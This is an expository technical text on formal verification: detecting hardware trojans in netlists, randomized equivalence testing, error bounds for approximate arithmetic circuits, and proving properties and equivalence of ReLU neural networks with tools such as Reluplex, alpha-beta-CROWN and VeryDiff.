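Unlike the Pentium fault, which was an accident, a hardware trojan is malicious logic hidden in a chip. The trojan's designer can choose a trigger that tests are unlikely to activate. Subramanyan and colleagues planted one trojan in a voting machine and another in the 8051 microcontroller to see whether their module-recovery tool would help an analyst find them.

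A secret sequence of seven key presses activates the voting machine's trojan. The attacker then selects a candidate, who receives all later votes until somebody enters the sequence again. In the 8051, the trigger is five XOR instructions in a row. After that, the arithmetic unit sends only zeros to the accumulator, the register that normally receives its results.

Subramanyan and colleagues don't give the probability of hitting either trigger by chance. If the voting machine had ten keys, a random sequence of seven would match about once in ten million attempts, so a tester would need about 46 million attempts. That is feasible on a fast simulator, but the attacker can make the trigger longer. Each extra key adds a little logic to the trojan and multiplies the number of attempts needed by ten. A 128-bit trigger code would reduce p to 2^−128 with a few hundred gates.

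If the tester draws the inputs at random after the attacker has finished the design, the attacker still can't hide a difference that affects many inputs. But the attacker needs only one input on which the chip misbehaves, and will supply it deliberately, so showing that the trigger is rare provides no protection. Tests with ordinary software may be even less useful than random ones, because normal programs might never contain five XORs in a row.

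A search through the netlist can find the trojan without activating it. In the 8051, the tool found an extra counter, which turned out to count consecutive XOR instructions. It also found logic that could force the arithmetic unit's output to zero. Decoders connected to the counter controlled this logic. In the voting machine, the tool found the decoders that recognized the secret sequence and a multiplexer that selected either the button a voter had pressed or a stored number.

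These findings are promising, but an analyst using the tool still has to decide what is malicious. The researchers knew what they had planted. They argue that an analyst who didn't know would very likely have found it too, but they did not test this with independent analysts.

If the analyst had a trusted description of the chip as well as the netlist and datasheet, an equivalence checker could compare the netlist with that description. With the flip-flops as free inputs, it could set the counter directly to the triggering value and report the difference, without having to find the five instructions.

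### Testing with numbers other than 0 and 1

Random testing works much better when the test values don't have to be bits. Blum, Chandra and Wegman (1980), in *Equivalence of Free Boolean Graphs can be Decided Probabilistically in Polynomial Time*, applied this idea to free Boolean graphs, a more flexible kind of decision diagram in which different paths can test the variables in different orders, as long as no path tests the same variable twice. Two different free Boolean graphs can represent the same function, so comparing their shapes, which works for BDDs, isn't enough to decide whether they are equivalent.

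The first step is to turn each graph into a polynomial. If a node tests x, and its exits for 0 and 1 lead to parts with values f₀ and f₁, the node has the value (1 − x)f₀ + xf₁. This equals f₀ when x is 0 and f₁ when x is 1, but it also works for other numbers. A program can therefore evaluate the whole graph at any numbers with one short calculation per node. It works modulo a large prime q, keeping only the remainder after dividing by q.

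The functions a OR b and a XOR b differ on one input in four. Their polynomials are a + b − ab and a + b − 2ab, so the difference is ab. Modulo 101, the test values a = 3 and b = 5 give 94 for the first function and 79 for the second. Random test values give the same result for both functions only if a or b is 0, which happens about 2% of the time.

The advantage grows as the difference gets rarer. Suppose one function is always 0 and the other is 1 only when all 128 of its inputs are 1. A single test on random bits exposes the difference with probability 2^−128. As polynomials, the functions differ by the product of all 128 variables, which is 0 modulo q only if at least one variable is 0. If q is 2^61 − 1, a single test on random values modulo q misses the difference with probability about 6 × 10^−17.

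The Schwartz–Zippel bound gives the general rule. If a polynomial of degree d is not identically zero, it equals zero at a random point modulo q with probability at most d/q. For these graphs, d is at most the number of variables, n, and a short argument gives the bound:

1. Pick a variable x that appears in the difference and write the difference as A + Bx, where A and B don't contain x.
2. B is a nonzero polynomial with at most n − 1 variables. By the same argument, it equals zero at a random point with probability at most (n − 1)/q.
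3. If B isn't zero at that point, exactly one of the q possible values of x makes A + Bx zero, which adds at most 1/q.

If two graphs compute different functions, their polynomials differ by 1 or −1 on some input of bits, so the difference between them can't be the zero polynomial. If the graphs compute the same function, their polynomials are identical. This is because no path tests a variable twice, so the polynomials contain no squares, and only one such polynomial represents each function, as in the algebraic proofs for multipliers. A mismatch therefore proves that the functions differ, and different functions produce a match with probability at most n/q. Repeating the test with new random values reduces this probability.

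The same method fails when applied directly to a netlist. The gate a AND a computes the same function as a wire carrying a, but replacing the gate with its polynomial gives a². At a = 3 the values are 9 and 3, so the test wrongly reports that the two circuits differ. Removing the squares can require multiplying out the whole polynomial, which may become enormous. So the analyst first needs a small free graph for each circuit, and for many circuits nobody knows how to build one.

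The value at a random point serves as a short fingerprint, or hash code, of the function. Abraham, Fussell and Bitner also studied such hash codes in *Probabilistic verification of Boolean functions* (1993). The chance of error comes from the tester's random numbers, not the inputs the chip will later receive, so an attacker can't exploit it without knowing those numbers before finishing the circuit.

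### Circuits that are wrong by a known amount

Engineers deliberately build adders and multipliers that give some wrong answers, to save space and power where small errors don't matter. The disagreement rate can be misleading for such circuits. For example, two imaginary adders might each take two 8-bit numbers and give a 9-bit output. Adder A treats the lowest two bits of each number as 0. Adder B is exact except for one pair of numbers, for which it gets the top bit wrong.

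| | Adder A | Adder B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 93.75% | 0.0015% |
| Mean absolute error | 3 | 0.004 |
| Worst-case error | 6 | 256 |

Only adder A guarantees that every sum is within 6 of the correct value (epsilon-equivalence with ε = 6), although adder B looks far better in the first two rows.

To prove such a bound, an engineer changes the miter so that it subtracts one result from the other and outputs 1 only if the difference exceeds ε. If a SAT solver proves the output is never 1, the bound holds for every input. Repeating the proof with different values of ε gives the exact worst-case error. *Optimization of BDD-based Approximation Error Metrics Calculations* (2022) reports that SAT solvers can determine the worst-case error of multipliers with up to 32 bits.

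That is larger than the pairs of unrelated multipliers on which solvers get stuck. One likely reason is that an approximate circuit often starts as a copy of the exact one and keeps many of its gates. The designer can also choose a circuit that is easy to verify, whereas a reverse engineer has to work with whatever circuit is on the chip. *Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits* (2020) describes a program that finds easily verified approximate circuits by limiting the solver's effort during the search.

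A small worst-case error isn't always enough for the rest of the system. Adder A never gives a sum that is too high, so if a program adds up thousands of its results, the errors accumulate instead of cancelling. *Designing Approximate Arithmetic Circuits with Combined Error Constraints* (2022) notes the same bias in multipliers that drop their lowest bits, and therefore also restricts how the errors are distributed. It further requires a multiplier to give the correct result when either number is 0.

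### Counting the inputs that differ

A program can also calculate the exact disagreement rate by counting the inputs for which the miter outputs 1 and dividing by the number of possible inputs. A BDD of the miter makes this easy. The program starts at the answers, 0 and 1, and works back to the first node, giving each node the average of the values at its two exits. The first node's value is the disagreement rate.

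Suppose an approximate full adder computes its outgoing carry as a AND b, ignoring the incoming carry c. The outgoing carry is wrong when c is 1 and exactly one of a and b is 1, which is the case for two of the eight possible inputs. The error rate is 0 when c is 0 and 1/2 when c is 1, for an average of 1/4.

This calculation assumes that every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If c is 1 only a tenth of the time, and the bits are independent, the rate falls to 1/20. If a and b always differ and c is always 1, the carry is wrong every time.

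Counting the inputs on which two circuits differ is at least as hard as proving the circuits equivalent, because a count of zero proves equivalence. A SAT solver can stop at the first difference it finds, but a count must include them all. *Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits* therefore uses SAT solvers for worst-case bounds and describes BDDs as the tool for average errors and error probabilities. BDDs become too large for most multipliers of practical size.

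A low disagreement rate in tests can stay low under a different input distribution if the two distributions are similar enough. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in the tests, the disagreement rate can be at most k times as high. With a rate of 10^−12 and k = 1,000, it is at most one in a billion. But an attacker who always sends the same 128-bit input makes that input 2^128 times as likely as it is under uniform testing, so the limit is useless unless the original rate was zero.

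The guarantees therefore differ in what can invalidate them:

| Guarantee | What it covers | What can invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact proof on a care set | Every input in the set | Inputs outside the set |
| Proved worst-case error | Every input | Later logic that magnifies small errors |
| Randomized identity test | Every input, with a tiny chance of error | An attacker who can predict the random numbers |
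| Counted disagreement rate or mean error | An average over a stated distribution | A different distribution in use |
| Random tests without a failure | An upper limit on the disagreement rate for the tested distribution | A different distribution in use |

The last row also applies to tests of neural networks. A million test inputs without a failure can't rule out, with 99% confidence, a failure rate of four in a million. For a language model, nobody can write down the distribution of inputs that users will send.

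## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked exactly

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small neural networks to choose its advice. Each network has five inputs, which describe the movements of the aircraft and another one nearby, and 300 ReLU units in six layers of 50. Each of its five outputs is the score for one piece of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

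The inputs are real numbers, so there are infinitely many of them and no amount of testing could cover them all. Even so, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved statements about these networks that hold for every input in a stated region:

- The advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.
- The advice is never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.
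- Around certain inputs, small changes don't alter the advice.

### Dividing the inputs into cases

A very small network shows how such a proof works. It has two units and computes f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The claim is that f(x) = x for every real number x, and two cases are enough to prove it:

- If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so f(x) = x − 0 = x.
- If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so f(x) = 0 − (−x) = x.

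Each case fixes the activation pattern, which makes the network linear, so the proof can cover all the inputs in that case at once.

For a larger network, a program turns each activation pattern into a linear program, which is a list of linear equations and inequalities. Standard algorithms quickly find a solution to such a list or prove that none exists. To check that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away, the list would contain these conditions:

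1. The inputs lie in the region where the other aircraft is far away.
2. Each unit that the pattern marks as on has a sum of at least 0 and outputs that sum. Each unit marked as off has a sum of at most 0 and outputs 0.
3. Some other piece of advice has a lower score than "clear of conflict".

A solution would be a counterexample. If no pattern has a solution, the property holds throughout the region. Checking a miter answers the same kind of question about bits.

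The difficulty is that 300 units have 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of them can't occur, just as the two units of f can't both be on. Each of the 50 units in the first layer switches on or off at a flat boundary, and 50 flat boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Each later layer can divide every existing piece into at most that many smaller ones. After six layers, the limit is about 1.8 × 10^38 pieces, roughly half the number of possible inputs to a 64-bit adder. Checking the patterns one by one is therefore no more practical than checking the adder's inputs that way.

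### Reluplex and delayed guesses

Katz and colleagues avoided most of these cases by not deciding in advance which units are on. Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It gives each unit two variables, one for the sum that enters the unit and one for its output. At first, the output variable can differ from what the unit would compute from that sum. Reluplex then corrects these mismatches one at a time.

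Suppose the program is looking for an input to the two-unit network that gives an output of 0.5. It starts with every variable at 0 and proceeds as follows:

1. The output has to be 0.5, so the program sets the first unit's output to 0.5.
2. That unit's sum is still 0, which doesn't match, so the program changes the sum to 0.5. This makes x = 0.5.
3. The second unit's sum is now −0.5, and its output of 0 is already correct.

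If repairs settle every unit, Reluplex has found a solution without considering separate cases. If not, it guesses whether an unsettled unit is on or off and backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction, as a SAT solver would. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore many of the units. Earlier specialized tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

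### Bounds, branching and cuts

Most of the leading tools now begin by calculating bounds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes several ways to do this, and the two-unit network shows how they differ. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the tool has to calculate a bound on how far f(x) can be from x.

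The simplest method is to track the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. Both units output values between 0 and 1, so f(x) lies between −1 and 1, and f(x) − x lies between −2 and 2. The true difference is always 0, but the bounds are loose because the method treats the two units and x as if they could vary independently.

Linear bounds keep the connection to x. If a unit's sum z is never negative, the unit is always on, and if z is never positive, it is always off. A unit is undecided if z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. For an undecided unit, the tool encloses the bent graph of ReLU between two straight lines:

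λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. With λ = 1/2, the tool gets

f(x) − x ≤ (x + 1)/2 + x/2 − x = 1/2,

and in the same way the difference is at least −1/2. With λ = 0 the limits would be only −1 and 1, so good tools adjust the slopes to get the tightest result.

Bounds alone may not be tight enough. In that case the tool branches, which means that it picks an undecided unit and considers separately the inputs for which it is on and those for which it is off. If the first unit of f is on, x is at least 0, so the second unit's sum can't be positive and that unit is off. The bounds are now exact:

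| Method | Proved limit on the size of f(x) − x |
|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 2 |
| Linear bounds with λ = 0 | 1 |
| Linear bounds with λ = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Linear bounds after branching | 0 |

Most proofs don't need exact bounds. To show that f(x) is always below 2, for example, the tool can use f(x) ≤ x + 1/2 ≤ 1.5 without branching. In a large network, the bounds may settle a case while hundreds of units are still undecided, so the tool doesn't have to check the huge number of activation patterns those units could form. Tools that branch in this way are complete for ReLU networks, meaning that with enough time they always find either a proof or a counterexample. A tool that only calculates bounds may return "unknown".

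If a network has few inputs, as ACAS Xu does, a tool can also branch by cutting the input region into smaller boxes. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds and leave fewer units undecided.

A third technique adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every real solution satisfies but some approximate solutions violate. Let p be 1 if the first unit of f is on and 0 if it is off, and let q be the same for the second unit. The two units can't both be on, so p + q ≤ 1. Without that inequality, a linear approximation that allows fractions might include p = q = 0.8. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe how to derive such inequalities from the branches the search has already explored. These inequalities serve much the same purpose as a SAT solver's learned clauses.

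The tool α,β-CROWN combines all three techniques and has won the main annual competition every year since 2021. It calculates bounds for thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor, without solving a linear program for each. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), its developers describe a newer step that discards those parts of a region that can't contain a counterexample. They say this cut the total running time by more than half on one type of control problem.

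### From days to under two minutes

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verifiers. The test has ten properties, four that apply to all 45 networks and six that apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. These tools ran on modern graphics processors, so better methods explain only part of the improvement.

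The competition also included a deliberately simple tool that looks for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never branches. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. Many of the other 85 proofs probably depend on branching.

These proofs are as general as the adder proofs, since they cover every input in the region, but they establish much less about what the network computes. The adder's specification gives the correct output for every input, whereas the ten ACAS Xu properties only rule out certain kinds of bad advice. A network could satisfy all ten and still give poor advice in a situation none of them covers. The proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although a computer rounds its results.

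### Larger networks and smaller regions

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, on networks of a few hundred to 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The simple tool without branching solved 46%.

These percentages don't measure success on typical networks, because the people who propose the problems often remove easy ones or choose hard ones on purpose. The type of problem makes a large difference:

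| Problems | Parameters | Inputs | Region covered by each proof | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Part of the input space | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | All states within stated limits | 12 of 12 |
| Generated images of a road | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |

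The safety certificates come closest to a proof about a network's whole input space. Each certificate is a network meant to show that a controlled system that starts in a safe state will stay safe. A certificate is useful only if it holds everywhere, so the tools had to check every state within the limits. They proved six certificates correct and found counterexamples for the other six, but these networks are tiny.

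The road-image networks are up to 5,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network, yet the best tools solved all but one of the road-image problems. One likely reason is that the road-image networks have only five inputs each, which vary within small ranges.

For image classifiers, nearly all the proofs concern local robustness. Each one shows that the label of a given image stays the same however its pixels change within a small limit. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values from 0 to 255. If each value can stay the same or go up or down by one, the proof covers up to 3^3072 images, or about 10^1466. That is far too many to test, so the proof is valuable, but it covers only about one in 10^5932 of the roughly 10^7398 possible images of this size.

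Proving the same thing for every test image doesn't extend the guarantee to new images. It would also be hard to say what a proof for all images should establish, because most possible images are random noise with no correct label.

Even these local proofs can take too long. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six image classifiers whose training was designed to make them easier to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries and ran out of time on 2,994, or 5%. Two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers differed mainly in width:

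| | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on test images | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Correct and proved robust | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| No answer after 1,000 seconds | 6.6% | 14.3% |

The wider network was slightly more accurate, but the tool could prove less about it. The 2026 competition used 60 of these queries, including some that had timed out, and the best tool solved 38 of them.

The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network computes its function. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove. For multipliers, too, the difficulty depends on the architecture as well as the function.

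Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. The bound calculations need more memory, and standard tools have to fit everything on one graphics processor.

### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier can have bugs, and the competition has no general way to detect a false proof. If one tool claims a proof and another claims a counterexample, the organizers run the network on the counterexample to check whether it violates the property. If every tool misses the counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed. Some problems therefore contain deliberately hidden counterexamples or have answers known in advance.

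In 2026 the competition's organizers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. Researchers have begun to make verifiers output proofs that a separate program can check, as SAT solvers do, but the competition doesn't yet require it. Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal.

Checkable proofs may become more necessary as AI systems write more of the verification tools. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. A language model thus wrote the checker itself, whereas in the netlist-recovery system LOCA, language models only made the guesses.

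### The same worst case as for circuits

Katz and colleagues also showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. Deciding whether the property holds is therefore coNP-complete, like deciding whether two Boolean circuits are equivalent.

The question is in NP because an activation pattern is a short certificate. Given the right pattern, a computer can find the counterexample by solving one linear program. To show that the question is also as hard as any other in NP, Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, builds a ReLU network that counts the true clauses in a Boolean formula with three conditions per clause. The network has one input z for each variable, and its output can reach m, the number of clauses, only if some assignment makes every clause true.

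The inputs can also be fractions, which might seem to allow cheating. Wurm prevents this by computing one signal for "the variable is true" and another for "the variable is false":

| z | Signal for true | Signal for false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A fraction never gives a stronger signal than the 0 or 1 it rounds to, so using a fraction can't help satisfy a clause. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 1,201 units. A verifier that was always fast on ReLU networks would therefore be a fast SAT solver.

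Proofs succeed on 64-bit adders but often time out on image classifiers. The worst case is comparable for circuits and ReLU networks, so it can't explain this difference. A more likely reason is that the adder proof carries forward exact facts, while a network verifier usually carries forward ranges of possible values. Once the program proves two carries in the adder exactly equal, it can discard the logic behind them. In a network, the slack in the ranges can grow with each layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw this when they replaced some linear bounds with simple intervals to save memory. The final bounds moved by up to 6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

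Some questions about networks are harder than ordinary verification. Wurm proves that looking for a hidden trigger, a change that causes the wrong answer on every input in a set, is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than ordinary verification if the trigger's values come from a fixed list. Searching for a control setting that makes an arithmetic unit add correctly for all operands has the same "there exists, for all" form. If the weights can also vary, for example because of memory faults, each unit multiplies two unknowns, so verification becomes at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers, even if the network has no ReLUs.

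### Narrow networks and repeated steps

In a Boolean circuit, a proof is easier if only a few wires connect one part to the next, because each wire carries one bit. This doesn't hold for networks that compute with real numbers. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification remains NP-complete even if no layer has more than four ReLU units.

The reason is that one real number can store any number of bits. Bournez and colleagues write each bit as a base-4 digit, with 1 for a 0 and 3 for a 1. The bits 101 become 0.313 in base 4, which is 0.859375 in decimal. The number is below 0.5 if the first bit is 0 and at least 0.75 if it is 1. This gap lets a ReLU network read the bit reliably even though its output can't jump from one value to another. One of the four values records any invalid digit, so inputs that don't encode bits can't produce a false solution.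 The construction needs exact arithmetic, so it doesn't show that a four-unit network on real hardware could store unlimited information.

Bournez and colleagues also study what happens when a network's output becomes its next input. This matters for controllers, since a single piece of good advice doesn't guarantee that an aircraft stays safe over a whole encounter. They ask whether any starting point in a region can reach a forbidden region, and the answer depends on the number of steps:

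| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty for networks of width four |
|---|---|
| The input contains one mark for each step | NP-complete |
| The input gives the limit as a binary number | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

The second row is much harder than the first because a short binary number can stand for a huge number of steps: a limit of a million takes only 20 bits to write. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve its hardest problems. In the third row, no algorithm can always give the right answer, because a fixed network of width four can simulate any computer program.

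### Networks with random noise in their weights

NP-completeness concerns the networks that are hardest to verify, which might be so carefully constructed that a small change would make them easy to verify. Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian about one such change, adding random noise to every weight and constant of a ReLU network. No verifier that is always correct and always finishes can give exact answers about the noisy networks in polynomial time on average, unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe they can't.

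The noise is random, but the network it is added to can still be the worst possible one, so the result doesn't show that networks trained on real data are usually hard to verify. No known theorem explains which trained networks will be easy to verify, so people mostly find out by running the tools, as they do with circuits.

### Smooth units and transformers

Many networks use smooth functions such as tanh, sigmoid or GELU instead of ReLU. These functions have no straight pieces, so no finite list of activation patterns covers every case exactly. Exact verification also leads to equations with exponentials. Bournez and colleagues note that whether an algorithm can always decide such problems depends on unproved hypotheses.

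The usual remedy is to allow a tolerance δ. The verifier must report a problem if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and report that the network is safe if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. Bournez and colleagues prove that verification with this tolerance is NP-complete for all the common smooth functions, even if no layer has more than six units. It is therefore in the same complexity class as verification of ReLU networks.

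Tools can still enclose a smooth curve between straight lines and split its range into smaller pieces. Each split tightens the bounds but never makes them exact, so this method works best when the property holds by some margin.

The theorem covers networks that apply a fixed function to weighted sums. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also contain attention layers, which multiply computed values together. α,β-CROWN can calculate bounds for these layers, but the two models in the competition's transformer benchmark are very small. They have two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their developers reduced the number of layers and attention heads and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. Each query allows every color value to change by at most one step out of 255.

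## A network compared with its compressed or rewritten copy

The ten ACAS Xu properties cover only part of what the networks should do, because nobody has written down the right advice for every situation. An engineer who has two networks for the same task can avoid this problem by using one as the specification for the other. Such pairs often come from compression. To make a trained network faster or smaller, engineers prune it (remove units or weights that seem to matter little) or store its weights with fewer digits, and sometimes retrain it briefly. They then want to know whether the copy still behaves like the original.

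### Why exact equality fails

Suppose compression changes one weight of the two-unit network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which outputs x, from 1 to 0.999:

g(x) = ReLU(0.999x) − ReLU(−x)

The outputs now differ by 0.001x for every positive x, so the two networks are not exactly equivalent, but the difference never exceeds 0.001 on inputs from 0 to 1.

A program that optimizes a netlist is supposed to preserve the netlist's function exactly, so any difference is a bug. Engineers who compress a neural network change its function on purpose, so a check for exact equivalence would nearly always fail, and they would learn nothing new from it.

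Engineers therefore usually check one of two weaker requirements. Epsilon-equivalence requires the label scores of networks f₁ and f₂ to satisfy |f₁,ᵢ(x) − f₂,ᵢ(x)| ≤ ε for every label i and every input x in a stated region. The other requirement is that both networks give the same top answer throughout the region. Epsilon-equivalent networks can give different top answers where the top scores are nearly tied, and networks with the same top answer can have very different scores. *Revisiting Differential Verification* reports pruned digit classifiers that meet one requirement and fail the other.

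When an engineer compresses a network in several stages, the limits on score changes add up. If each stage changes the scores by at most 0.05, two stages can change them by as much as 0.1. But if each stage preserves the top answer, the final copy gives the same top answer as the original network.

### Following the difference

An ordinary verifier can check epsilon-equivalence if an engineer joins the two networks into one that outputs f₁(x) − f₂(x), much as a miter joins two circuits, but this works badly. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) joined a network to an exact copy of itself and used two leading tools of the time to try to prove that the difference was nearly 0. DeepPoly, which only calculates bounds, couldn't prove it, and ReluVal, which also splits the input region, ran out of time after several hours.

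The tools fail because they don't account for both networks receiving the same input. For x between −1 and 1, subtracting the ranges of 2.1x and 2x gives a difference of up to 4.1, although the true difference never exceeds 0.1. Keeping x as a symbol solves this for linear functions, but when a ReLU unit's input could be either positive or negative, the tool has to approximate the unit's output and again loses the connection between the two networks.

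Paulsen and colleagues instead pair each unit with the unit in the same position in the other network, and carry a bound on the difference between the two through both networks at once. This is called differential verification. It needs a rule for weights and a rule for ReLU. If paired units output y₁ and y₂, and the next layer multiplies them by w₁ and w₂, then

w₁y₁ − w₂y₂ = w₁(y₁ − y₂) + (w₁ − w₂)y₂.

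The term w₁(y₁ − y₂) scales the existing difference, and (w₁ − w₂)y₂ adds the difference from the changed weight. ReLU can shrink a difference but never enlarge it. The difference passes through unchanged if both units are on and disappears if both are off.

For f and g on inputs from −1 to 1, this gives a far tighter bound than analyzing each network alone:

| Quantity | Range in f | Range in g | Bound on the difference |
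|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first unit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Output of the second unit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Output of the network | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0.999 | 0.001 |

Subtracting the ranges in the last row would give a bound of 2. Tracking the difference itself gives a bound of 0.001, which is the exact worst case, and requires no splitting.

If the bound still exceeds ε, ReluDiff tests some sample inputs for a counterexample and then splits the input region along the input that most affects the difference between the networks. This may not be the input that most affects their outputs.

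### From 16-bit weights to pruned networks

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks whose weights they had cut from 32 bits to 16. The tolerance was 0.05 for the ACAS Xu networks, whose scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, and 1 for the digit classifiers, whose scores typically run from −10 to 10. The table shows how many problems each tool proved within 30 minutes.

| Networks and regions | ReLU units | Problems | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
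|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, parts of the input space | 300 | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| Digits, every pixel changes slightly | 300 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| Digits, every pixel changes slightly | 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, every pixel changes slightly | 4,096 | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, three pixels change freely | 300 to 4,096 | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Human activity from phone sensors | 500 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

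On one ACAS Xu property, ReluDiff finished all 42 networks in under a minute, while ReluVal needed more than six hours. ReluVal checked over 66 million pieces of the input region, about a thousand times as many as ReluDiff.

A successor, *NeuroDiff* (2020), tightened the bounds by approximating the difference between two ReLU units more closely. VeryDiff, a later tool from *Revisiting Differential Verification*, changed the form of the bounds by writing each quantity as a fixed number plus multiples of variables that range from −1 to 1. Quantities that depend on the same input share variables, so their common parts cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

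VeryDiff adds a new variable for the approximation error of each undecided ReLU unit. For x between −1 and 1, it writes ReLU(x) as 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e, where e is the new variable. If it analyzed two identical units separately, they would get different variables e₁ and e₂, and the difference 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ could be as large as 0.5. VeryDiff therefore also keeps a description of the difference itself, which starts at 0 and stays at 0 for identical networks.

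VeryDiff's developers compared it with the general verifier α,β-CROWN and with the tool from *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, which works through the linear regions of both networks. The ACAS Xu copies had lost 5% to 30% of their units. The digit classifier had 200 units, and its copy had lost 5% of them.

| Result within two minutes | VeryDiff | α,β-CROWN | Path enumeration |
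|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (306 problems): proofs | 150 | 121 | 37 |
| ACAS Xu: counterexamples | 153 | 150 | 142 |
| Digits (701 problems): proofs | 352 | 175 | 0 |
| Digits: counterexamples | 62 | 110 | 103 |

On ACAS Xu problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN. But all the tools ran on a single processor thread, and α,β-CROWN normally gets much of its speed from a graphics processor.

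A better test of the idea is to switch off only the difference bounds in VeryDiff. This reduced the number of proofs from 352 to 23 for the digit classifier, but only from 150 to 149 for ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so a tool can make up for loose bounds by splitting the input region into small boxes, which it can't do with the digit classifier's 784 pixels.

Retraining makes the problem harder. When the developers pruned digit classifiers by 21% or 51% and then trained them further, VeryDiff settled only 794 of 3,200 problems, proving 484 and finding counterexamples for 310. Without difference bounds, it proved 106.

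These proofs also leave out some rounding errors. ReluDiff rounds every calculated bound outwards, which protects against errors in the verifier's own arithmetic but doesn't cover rounding when the networks themselves run. *Revisiting Differential Verification* notes that no available equivalence tool comes with a sound argument covering this second kind of rounding, so it excludes ReluDiff's 16-bit networks.

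### Why the top answer needs a margin

Difference bounds don't help prove that two networks give the same top answer. In VeryDiff's tests, they slightly reduced the number of proofs because calculating them took time the tool could have spent on splitting.

Suppose the original gives label A a higher score than label B, and the tool has proved that A's lead changes by at most 0.5 in the copy. If A leads by 0.1 in the original, B could win in the copy by up to 0.4. The bound rules this out only if A leads by more than 0.5 in the original, but the requirement covers every input on which A leads by any amount.

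VeryDiff's developers therefore propose a requirement with a margin: the copy must give the same answer wherever the original's confidence is at least δ. Classifiers commonly calculate the confidence in label i from the scores z as

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₘ)).

The confidences add up to 1, so if label i has at least δ, no other label can have more than 1 − δ. Label i therefore leads every other label by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9, this lead is about 2.2, so the answers must agree if the tool can prove that no lead changes by more than that.

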